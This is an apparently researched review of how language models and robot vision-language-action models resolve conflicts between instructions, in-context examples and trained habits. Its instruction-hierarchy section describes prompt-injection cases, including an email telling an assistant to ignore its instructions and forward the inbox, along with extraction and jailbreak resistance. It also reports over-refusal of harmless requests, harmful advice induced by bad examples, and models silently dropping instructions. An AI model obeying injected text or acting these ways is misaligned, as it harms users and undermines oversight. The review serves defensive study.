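The true answer in the middle layers may also be just an intermediate step in the calculation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high. It argues that models handle these prompts and prompts with false labels in a similar way, by computing a first result and then changing it. A model that has learned to flip labels might first compute "positive" and then turn it into "negative". Stopping the computation at a middle layer would then give the true label, even though the two labels never competed to be the answer.

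### One wrong example among several

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* studies contradictory examples in tasks where the model's prior doesn't help. In one task, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. Most of the examples might fit addition, while one fits multiplication. The researchers tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

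A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, and accuracy still fell when seven correct examples accompanied the wrong one. When the wrong example made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the model used that example's operation 81% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states could detect both operations in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed a preference for one of them forming only near the final layers.

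The researchers identified two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to a particular position and change their output a lot when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, reduce their support for the right answer when there is a wrong example. Masking a few heads from either group improved accuracy, but the gain was below 5% in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, group and number of heads, and it never reached 2% in Qwen3-4B. Only 2 combinations reached the paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of over 10%. Masking random heads made accuracy slightly worse, so the chosen heads matter, but they account for little of the accuracy lost to wrong examples.

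These prompts had no instruction specifying which operation to use, but the timing resembles what Halawi and colleagues found with false labels. In both studies, competing answers form inside the model, and late attention heads help determine which one it outputs. Those layers are therefore a sensible place to look when one of the competing answers comes from an instruction.

### An instruction that decides between two inputs

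Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did include an instruction in *Instruction Anchor*. They gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, and told the models which one to use. They worked mostly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

The researchers first blocked attention between chosen parts of the prompt. Stopping the new answer from attending directly to the image or the text made little difference, but stopping the instruction's tokens from doing so made the model much less likely to favor the right source. The words that named the source mattered, while nearby words about the answer's format did not. They also applied the logit lens to the instruction's tokens. When the model had followed the instruction, the answer they read from these tokens in the deeper layers matched its final answer over 95% of the time.

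The researchers then took cases in which the model had followed the instruction and blocked 40 heads, about 5% of the total, by setting their output to zero. When told to go by the text, the model now did so in only around 40% of cases, down from 100%. Blocking random heads had little effect. The targeted heads also seem fairly specialized, since blocking 30 of them lowered Qwen's score on a general test of following instructions only from 66.4% to 65.3%. In cases where the model had used the wrong source, amplifying 30 heads made it use the right one up to about 60% of the time.

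These effects are far larger than those of masking heads in the study of contradictory examples. But the instruction here determines which of two other inputs the model follows, whereas in the translation prompt the instruction is one of the two conflicting inputs.

The prompts are also ordered differently. A model reads from left to right, so a token can draw information only from earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues put the instruction after the image and the text, so its tokens could draw on both. Camassa and Shiller put the instruction first, so nothing the model computes at the words "translate into Russian" can depend on the French replies that come later. The model must therefore choose between the instruction and the examples further on, perhaps at the marker that opens the new reply. The heads that Zhang and colleagues found might do something similar there, but their experiment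 can't show this.

### Is copying to blame for single-word replies?

Camassa and Shiller did not look inside any model to check their copying proposal. They cite Yin and Steinhardt to support it, but those results mostly suggest that copying heads matter less than people had thought.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing one group could also remove some of the other's function. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each group while sparing the strongest heads of the other type. Removing a head meant replacing its output with its average output. They tested the models on 19 tasks with 10 examples each.

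In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the difference grew with model size. The paper plots these losses but doesn't give a single figure for them. Earlier work, including *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), had treated induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. But it measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

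This doesn't refute the copying proposal either. Yin and Steinhardt chose tasks in which the right answer was not already in the prompt, so copying could not have produced it. In the "EU" conversations, the planted answer appears in the prompt up to 50 times, which is where induction heads should be most useful.

In its favor, the proposal explains why several models gave up a fixed-phrase instruction after a single contrary turn, since an induction head needs only one earlier occurrence of a pattern to copy it. It also fits the result that telling a model to read and classify each question helped little when the planted reply never changed. Wan and colleagues found that agents that imitate their own earlier turns tended to attend to the matching positions in those turns, as an induction head would. They also found that training that weakened this pattern went along with better performance,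 but they say this is not definitive proof of a cause.

But copying can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction far more often when it had to say that the earth is round than when it had to say that it is flat, although the amount of repetition was the same. With the longer phrases, copying could also support both answers. Once the model has written "The earth is", an induction head can match those words both in the planted replies, where "flat" comes next, and in the instruction, where "round" comes next. The planted replies would then have the advantage only because there are more of them.

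Llama 3.3 is harder to explain because it almost never switched to the repeated phrase. It probably has induction heads, since *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies seven in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The proposal still needs to explain why copying determines the output in Gemma-3 27B but not in Llama 3.3.

The same study also found ten heads that respond when a prompt mentions an opinion about the answer. None met the study's criteria for an induction head or showed any sign of copying the tokens it attended to. A word in the prompt can therefore affect the answer through heads that don't copy it, so a model repeating "EU" is not enough to show that copying heads were responsible.

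A direct test would be fairly simple with an open model such as Gemma-3 27B. Researchers could use repeated random sequences to find its induction heads, remove the ones that contribute little to function vectors, and rerun the contrary turns. If single-word replies are so effective because the model copies them, it should then output "USA" much more often, while its results on free text should change little. Removing the same number of random heads in one control and function-vector heads in another would show whether the effect was specific to those induction heads. Running the test on Llama 3.3 would show whether its induction heads promote "EU" less strongly or whether something else outweighs them.

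Nobody seems to have published this test as of late 2026. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* might allow a cleaner version, because they have one dedicated copying head that does much of the work ordinary models spread across many heads. If someone trained such a model to follow instructions, they could turn that head off during the "EU" conversation and see which word the model produced.

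## Does it matter who gave the instruction and who produced the examples?

In the translation prompt, the instruction comes from the user and the French replies appear under the assistant's name. That could settle the conflict, because the user has the authority to set the task. OpenAI trains models to settle conflicts between instructions in roughly this way, by ranking them by the type of message they appear in. How this ranking applies to examples is less clear.

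### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. In one illustration, a user asks an email assistant to read out the latest message. Bob has written to ask for a meeting at 10, but his message also tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward him every email in the inbox. An assistant that gives all instructions equal weight might forward the emails.

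One proposed ranking puts system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs such as web pages and search results. The model should follow both instructions when they are compatible and the higher-ranked one when they conflict. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should switch to Spanish if the user asks, but it shouldn't become a gardening helper.

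Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of synthetic conversations. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts in different messages. The model learned to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, it learned to reply as if it had not seen the lower-ranked instruction. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in the user's text, which contains a statement that the model is now a greeting bot and an instruction to output "Howdy, partner!" The correct reply is "are, output", the verbs in the text.

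This training made the model 63% better at defending against attempts to extract its system message. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) extended the ranking to five levels and made the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

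### Examples at every level

Examples can appear in any of these messages. A developer can put sample replies in the system message, a user can paste some below a request, and an experimenter can insert them as assistant turns. A web page that the model looks up may also contain questions with answers.

Under the ranking, the model should reply to the translation prompt in Russian, because the instruction is in a user message and the French replies are in model outputs, which rank lower. By this standard, every French reply in Camassa and Shiller's experiment was a mistake.

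When the instruction and the examples are in the same message, the ranking can't settle which to follow, because both have the same authority. OpenAI's guide to repairing prompts favors the instruction in such cases, but not because of rank.

Sometimes the examples come from a higher-ranked source than the instruction. Suppose a developer's system message contains three sample replies in formal English but no rule about tone, and the user asks for slang. The user's request conflicts with the developer's message only if the developer included the samples to set the tone, rather than just happening to write formally. The model therefore has to work out what the samples are for before it can apply the ranking.

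The method Wallace and colleagues used for conflicting instructions doesn't carry over easily either. Ignoring the planted replies would produce the right answer in the translation prompt, but a model can't ignore its earlier replies in general. If the user says "make that shorter", the model has to use the reply it just wrote. It needs its earlier replies as a record of the conversation, but it shouldn't treat them as a rule for the next reply. In the training conversations Wallace and colleagues describe, instructions conflict with other instructions, so they don't directly train a model to make this distinction.

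### One contrary reply in the history

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier on 3,538 cases covering nine tasks. They compared prompts in which the different levels agreed with prompts in which they conflicted. As a baseline, they put all the compatible instructions into a single user message. These are scores out of 100 for doing what the highest-ranked instruction required:

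| Model | Single message | Levels agree | Levels conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o probably did best because OpenAI had trained it on the hierarchy. Using the system message to tell the models about the hierarchy hardly helped. GPT-4o's score on conflicts fell to 67.2, and Llama's rose only to 17.1.

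Llama 3.1 70B did worst here but was one of the best models at resisting contrary turns, so resisting a pattern and respecting the ranking seem to be different abilities. The result is also evidence against the suggestion that the Llama models resisted contrary turns because Meta had emphasized obeying system messages.

Most of these conflicts are between two instructions, but one set of tests isolates the effect of a contrary example. The system message gives a formatting rule, such as using only lowercase letters. The user makes a request, the assistant replies, and the user makes a second request. Zhang and colleagues varied which parts of the conversation went against the rule:

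| What goes against the rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Average of the six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 86.8 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| The earlier reply | 78.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
| The earlier request and reply | 73.2 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
| Both requests and the earlier reply | 28.6 | 6.3 | 17.7 |

A single contrary reply lowered the average by 10.7 points. This test includes the comparison missing from Camassa and Shiller's, so the presence of an earlier turn can't by itself explain the drop. Adding a contrary instruction to the latest request lowered the average much more, from 59.5 to 17.7. That instruction also came last in the input, so its position may have contributed.

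In another variant, the system message contained no rule. The earlier request and reply used the wrong format, and the user gave the rule in the latest message. The models averaged 84.2, close to the 85.9 they scored on the same task with everything in a single message. A contrary example evidently does little harm if a clear instruction follows it. But here the earlier reply had done what the user asked at the time, so the models had an obvious reason to treat it as out of date.

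### Position, role and label

A system message usually comes first, has its own role marker, and reads like a policy. If a model ignores it, any of these features could be the reason. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates the effects of these features by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing how it reaches the model.

The study used 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together. In one scenario, the system message contained two instructions, and the user, a tool result and a saved note each contained one. Each instruction required a different format for data field names. Qwen3-8B followed the instruction in the tool result, which the hierarchy ranks lowest.

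Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with and without reasoning, for 26 model settings in total. Their percentages are based only on replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the first won only 23% to 63% of the time. The families also differed in how much weight they gave to a policy at the start of the system message (or the developer message, in gpt-oss):

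| Family | Later instruction wins, neither in the system message | Opening policy wins against a later instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow the hierarchy, which is a plausible reason for the difference. But the family has only two models, and they also use a different chat format from the Qwen models. The gpt-oss models also often asked a question instead of acting. Counting every reply that didn't carry out exactly one side's instruction as a loss for the policy lowers the policy's share to 35% in the smaller gpt-oss model and 51% in the larger.

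Laddha and colleagues also moved the policy into a user message, still labeled as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, this made the policy more effective in all 26 settings, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This apparent reversal of the hierarchy may simply reflect the policy's position in the prompt. The chat templates put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy also changed where it stood relative to them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the policy was not clearly less effective in the system message in any setting.

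The instructions in these tests were mostly single lines. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues embedded them in realistic text, such as a page of notes or a system prompt of about 200 words. In pairs that didn't involve the system message, the later instruction won more than half the time in 25 of the 26 settings. The opening policy's share of wins also fell in gpt-oss, from 85% to 70% in the larger model and from 76% to 46% in the smaller one.

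### From competing instructions to examples

Laddha and colleagues tested only conflicts between instructions, but their results still matter for examples, which usually come after the instruction. If examples behave like instructions, contrary replies in separate messages should gain influence from coming later, while contrary examples placed below an instruction in the same message should lose influence. Camassa and Shiller's prompts put the contrary replies in separate messages. An easy test would be to move their French replies into the first user message, below the instruction. If the message boundary matters, more of the answers should then be in Russian.

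Examples may not behave this way. The models that Kossen and colleagues tested leaned towards whichever label mapping came last, even though the examples were all in one block of text. When instructions were in a single message, models showed the opposite tendency. The models in Kossen and colleagues' study were also much older, so the comparison is imperfect.

The position of the task also matters. In Qwen 3, the later instruction's advantage shrank by 17 to 29 points when both instructions came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may read as a correction to it. Contrary turns always come before the final question, so they wouldn't get this extra advantage.

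Someone who must keep doubtful examples in a prompt could try repeating the instruction after them. Moving the policy after the competing instruction raised its share of wins by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points in gpt-oss. Similarly, *IHEval* found that models handled a contrary history well when the rule was in the latest message. However, the same tendency would help an attacker whose text arrives late in the conversation.

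Explicit priorities may also work better than they used to. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a numbered priority and told the models that the lower number takes precedence. Qwen3.5-122B followed this rule 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. *IHEval* stated the ranking only in general terms, which barely helped older models. Some of the difference may come from the numbering, since it makes the task easier.

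### Bad examples and standing rules

Examples can conflict with rules a model learned in training, such as not giving reckless advice, even when the prompt contains no instruction about them. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin and colleagues found that a narrow set of bad examples in a prompt can lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that Afonin's team explains this as a conflict between safety and following the context. Afonin's team also found that instructions to put the context first made the effect stronger.

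Liu and colleagues tested whether misaligned answers resulted from the harmful text itself or from how the prompt presented it. They presented harmful advice about money or extreme sports either as an assistant's replies or as documents to consult. They then asked questions on a wide range of subjects. Another model judged whether the answers were misaligned, and people checked a sample.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of misaligned answers was below 1% when the advice appeared as documents and about 30 percentage points higher when it appeared as an assistant's replies. For a question about loneliness after moving abroad, the model suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people when it had seen the documents, but recommended cutting off the user's social support to force them to adapt when it had seen the replies. The difference was nearly as large when the researchers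 left out every question related to money, physical risk and other sensitive subjects.

The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behavior to continue. The question-and-answer format alone wasn't enough to cause it, since the same pairs had no effect when the prompt labeled them as negative examples. As with the developer's formal sample replies, the model has to work out what the examples are for.

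Whether the advice appeared in assistant replies or tool outputs made a difference for one model, Grok 4.1. In prompts that invited the model to continue the earlier behavior, Grok gave misaligned answers 35% of the time for money and 19% for sports when the advice was in earlier assistant replies, but less than 2% of the time when the same advice was in tool outputs. Gemini was about equally affected by both. Grok's results are roughly what one would expect from a model that ranks its own outputs above tool outputs, but Liu and colleagues didn't establish that this was the cause.

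GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between bad examples given as sample replies and those given as documents. Gemini did, but for financial advice the difference shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. With contrary turns, however, adding more examples generally made models less likely to follow the instruction.

An instruction about the examples could also stop the effect. In four tests by Liu and colleagues, 40% to 56% of answers were misaligned without a system message. With a system message that told the model to treat the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each test were misaligned. Camassa and Shiller's explanation that the contrary turns were planted had worked much less well, but it was in a user message, and the planted replies were harmless. Safety training may make a model more likely to reject harmful examples than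 to stop saying "EU". The system message isn't a proven defense, because Liu and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls its ranking the chain of command. *Our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and the company doesn't want models to pursue it autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command, which includes the *Model Spec* and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

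OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The new version puts this chain of command in a section on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values.

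A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should affect a model's understanding of what people want. Earlier replies in a conversation are such evidence. In the translation prompt, the chain of command favors Russian, but the user's silence about the French replies is some evidence that they want French. One way to reconcile the two principles is to use context to interpret an instruction but not to replace it, though there is little ambiguity in "Russian" for context to resolve.

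Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all favor the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The translation prompt would be a more useful example, because the two principles favor different languages.

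Asking the user, which OpenAI also encourages, would reveal a conflict. But when any of the 14 models that Laddha and colleagues tested followed one of two conflicting instructions, it mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 3% of those replies. Users usually couldn't have told from the reply that the model had dropped an instruction.

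## Do robots follow the command or the behaviour they were trained to imitate?

A robot that fails to follow an instruction usually makes a visible mistake, such as picking up the wrong object. The conflicting demonstrations are harder to spot because they are usually in the training data, so nothing in the robot's input contradicts the command.

### Learning by imitation

Engineers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a model that already connects images with words and training it further on recordings of camera images, commands and the movements that carried them out. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model learns to map the images and the command to the expert's movements. It copies what the expert did without working out why, unlike methods that infer a reward from demonstrations and language.

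Several models in this section, including π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, learn by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise *a*₀,

*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*) × *a*₀ + *t* × *a*

and the model learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, *a* − *a*₀. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in small steps until it has a short series of movements. The robot carries out some of them, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

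Training scores only the movements, so the model can rely on whichever input is easiest to use. Operators often record one task many times in one scene, so a picture of a cabinet nearly always comes with the command to open it, and the model can tell the task from the picture. The command also stays the same throughout a recording while the movements change. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that models therefore learn to treat the command as a label for the task, and finds that they don't reliably follow instructions about how to do it.

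Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, split the problem into two factors:

P(action | image, command) ∝ P(action | image) × P(command | action, image)

The first factor is a prior over movements, based on the picture alone. The second measures how well a movement fits the command.

In the earlier example of a mug and a sponge on a table, if half of the recordings show the robot lifting the mug and half show it lifting the sponge, each movement has a prior of 0.5. The command "pick up the sponge" then determines which movement the robot makes, because the second factor is 1 for lifting the sponge and 0 for lifting the mug. If every recording shows the robot lifting the mug, the prior for lifting the sponge is close to zero. The second factor is also 1 for every recorded movement, since they all came with the same command, so the model can fit the recordings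 of this scene without learning that factor.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put a limit on what such data can teach:

I(command; action | image) ≤ H(command | image)

Given the image, the left side measures how much information the command and the action share, and the right side measures how much uncertainty remains about the command. Both are about zero if the image is enough to identify the command.

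Real models don't calculate these factors separately, and most were trained on more varied data before being trained on a particular set of scenes. By this argument, they should have a strong tendency to repeat the behaviour they were trained to imitate, but keep some ability to use language.

### Robots with no command

Fang and colleagues tested the habit by removing the command. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects, and three models that their developers had already trained on it. These are average success rates:

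| Model | With the command | Without it | Without it, LIBERO-Goal only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

LIBERO-Goal is the part of the benchmark where ten tasks share one scene. A robot choosing among them without a command should succeed about 10% of the time, as two of the models did.

The low score for π0 doesn't show that it follows commands well, because an empty command is an unusual input and may simply have disrupted the model's movements. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model without commands. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with commands. On the three parts of LIBERO where each scene had one task, the model without commands scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. On LIBERO-Goal, it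 scored 9.8%, while the model with commands scored 97.4%.

When a scene only ever has one task, a robot can succeed from the picture alone, without a command. This isn't a fault, but it means a high score on these tests is poor evidence that a robot follows commands.

### New commands in familiar scenes

In February 2026, Fang and colleagues introduced LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot 50 new tasks that are feasible in them. Some involve objects that had only been part of the background, and others involve objects absent from the LIBERO training. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the right object and whether the robot finished the task, and did the same for the task it had originally learned in that scene:

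| Model | Touches the new object | Completes the new task | Touches the old object | Completes the old task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The robots could carry out a task, but they usually did the wrong one. To see how much the old object contributed to this, the researchers removed it from the scenes in one part of the benchmark. Average success on the new commands rose from 20% to 40%, so many of the earlier failures weren't due to a lack of skill. Removing a different object would show how much of the gain came from a less cluttered table.

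Newer models and physical robots have the same problem. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked robots in six real scenes for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 still picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. In simulation, two models that also learn to predict how a scene will change did no better.

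Language still has some effect on these models. On one part of LIBERO, replacing the nouns in a command with random ones lowered π0.5's success at the original task only from 98.2% to 96.6%, but replacing the whole command with an unrelated sentence lowered it to 64.9%. Simple classifiers could also identify the requested object from the models' internal activity, although the object's name rarely determined what the arm picked up.

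Robots can switch tasks when the command changes. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that earlier, weaker versions of its model often continued towards an object after the command had changed. In the tests it describes with the newer model, the arm briefly kept moving towards the old target, then turned and grasped the new one.

### More than one command for the same picture

If the problem is that each picture comes with only one command, engineers can add others. Recording every alternative would be expensive, so in *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated them from existing recordings, mainly of wheeled robots navigating.

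Suppose a recording shows a robot driving straight down a walkway. A program cuts the recording into simple segments such as "go forward" and "turn left". At each boundary, a vision-language model uses the picture to propose something else the robot could have done, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with the matching simple command, "turn right". A smaller controller, trained only on simple commands, then produces the movements for that turn, and the program attaches these movements to the recording as an alternative ending. The final model trains on all the versions. Since the same picture now appears with several commands that require different movements, the model can't predict what to do from the picture alone.

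On 27 navigation instructions in real buildings and a park, the resulting model did 27% better than one trained without the added commands. That must mean percentage points, since the researchers also report that the success rate roughly doubled. They found a similar gain for a robot arm when the table held objects irrelevant to the task: the model trained on the added commands succeeded twice as often. Both versions did about equally well when only the relevant objects were present. This supports the explanation, because language should matter most when the picture allows several tasks.

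Eleven people checked a sample of the generated data and judged about 70% of the alternative commands to be accurate. Many of the errors were movements that would probably have ended in a collision, but the trained model still avoided obstacles well.

A few real recordings can also help a lot. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 recordings of the main task in each real scene, plus zero, one or two recordings of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no recordings of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two.

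### Amplifying the command

Fang and colleagues' own remedy, counterfactual action guidance, works while the robot is running. The program calculates the movement twice, once with the command and once from the image alone. The difference between the two results is an estimate of the command's effect, which the program then enlarges:

*a*(guided) = *a*(image only) + ω × [*a*(with command) − *a*(image only)]

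Suppose the image alone would send the arm 10 cm to the right, towards the old object, while the requested object is on the left. Adding the command shortens the movement to 4 cm to the right, so the command's effect is 6 cm to the left. With ω = 1, the arm still moves 4 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, it moves 1 cm to the right. With ω = 3, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 8 cm to the left. Larger values further weaken the tendency to move towards the old object but eventually make the movements inaccurate.

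There are two ways to get the image-only movement. The program can delete the command from the same model's input, which requires no training, or it can use a separate model trained without commands. These are π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF:

| | Touches the new object | Completes the new task | Completes the old task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance, command deleted | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
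| Guidance, separate model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

With the separate model, the robot did the old tasks 24.7 points less often but the new tasks only 8.5 points more often. In many trials, the guidance seems to have stopped the robot from doing the wrong task without getting it to finish the right one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the model lacks. On real robots, guidance raised success by 17.2 points on average, and it also worked well alongside extra recordings. In the four alternative tasks, successes rose from 3 to 8 out of 40 with no recordings, from 8 to 20 with one and from 22 to 30 with two.

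Lian and colleagues apply a similar idea during training. They reward the model when its internal plan for a movement makes the command easier to guess than the picture alone does:

log P(command | action, image) − log P(command | image)

This raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. The tasks don't pit a new command against an old one in the same scene, so the result is only indirect evidence that the method would help when the two conflict.

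### Commands that trigger a memorized movement

Sometimes the command causes the habit, although all these remedies assume that the picture causes it and the command would correct it. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the command or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5. In 52% of them, the robot carried out the original task, as it would if it were going by the picture. In another 15%, it carried out a different task it had been trained on, which nobody had requested, evidently because the new wording had called up the wrong memorized movement.

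In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues separated the two causes in six models. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, leaving the command unchanged. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. The sixth, π0.5, reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials.

The researchers then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went where the scene's original task had required. The π0 models, and usually π0.5, responded to the command but went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

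This might also explain some of Jiang and colleagues' results. They recorded which object the robot went for, and a robot that returns to a remembered place will take whatever object is there.

π0.5 does have information about where the object is. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the model's attention from the object's name shifted to its new position in the image. The command can influence the movement by two routes. The parts of the model that process the image can read the command and pass on the location of the named object, or the parts that produce the movement can read the command directly.

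The researchers blocked one route at a time in 200 trials with moved objects. By a stricter count that excluded possible coincidences, the unmodified model reached the object 29 times. It reached the object 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the route through the image blocked. The same command was therefore pulling the arm towards the object through the image route and towards the object's old location through the direct route. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the model reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary training and testing would never reveal the problem.

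Fang and colleagues' guidance strengthens both the robot's response to the command's meaning and any habit the command triggers. When a can of soup and some butter had swapped places, the guidance lowered π0.5's successful reaches for the soup from 21 to 5 of 50, and the arm usually reached for the butter instead. It also lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. On three parts of LIBERO-CF, though, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised success from 12.3% to 17.9%. Strengthening the command helps when the scene triggers the habit, but it can make matters worse when the command itself triggers it.

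Zhang and colleagues' alternative adjusts each route separately. At each step of flow matching, the program calculates the model's predicted direction *v* and how much it changes when either route is blocked:

*v*(image route) = *v* − *v*(with the image route blocked)

*v*(direct route) = *v* − *v*(with the direct route blocked)

*v*(guided) = *v* + 5 × *v*(image route) − *v*(direct route)

On one set of moved objects, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name the model hadn't linked firmly to the right part of the image. On LIBERO-CF, its average success was 18.2%, about the same as with the simpler guidance.

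Chen and colleagues instead changed the training data, pairing one command with several arrangements of the objects. Each arrangement required a different movement, so the command alone could not determine where to go. *CAST* pairs one picture with several commands, so the picture alone can't determine the task. A robot that sometimes relies on the command alone and sometimes on the picture alone would presumably need both kinds of data.

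Chen and colleagues' method raised π0.5's success from 36% to 59% when objects were in swapped positions. On a real arm, it raised successes with objects in new positions from 3 to 35 in 40 trials, using the same number of recordings. But the arrangements have to look different from each other. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored each scene from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, probably because the model had learned two movements for a scene and couldn't distinguish the original from the mirrored version.

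These problems are still common in robots. *RoboFollow* (2026) tests recent models in scenes where the robot cannot tell which task to do without the command, and reports that existing remedies are insufficient.

### Robots given a demonstration and a command together

Some robots can also receive a demonstration at the time of the command, much as a chatbot receives examples in its prompt. Yao and colleagues note that video conveys motion and timing, while language expresses goals, constraints and corrections more compactly. *BC-Z* (2022) described an early system that could take either a command in words or a video, but not both at once, and that did worse with videos.

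In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) combined demonstrations and commands to teach a simulated robot. Suppose a demonstration shows a cup being placed in a red container at the front left of a table. If the containers then change places, the robot can't tell from the demonstration whether "red", "front" or "left" mattered, but a command can specify which. The demonstration in turn shows what an unfamiliar word in the command refers to. On tasks with new objects, colors and shapes, the robot succeeded 25.8% of the time with both, 20.8% with only a demonstration, and 17.1% with only a command. The demonstration and the command always described the same task, so the study shows that they can complement each other but not which one the robot would follow if they conflicted.

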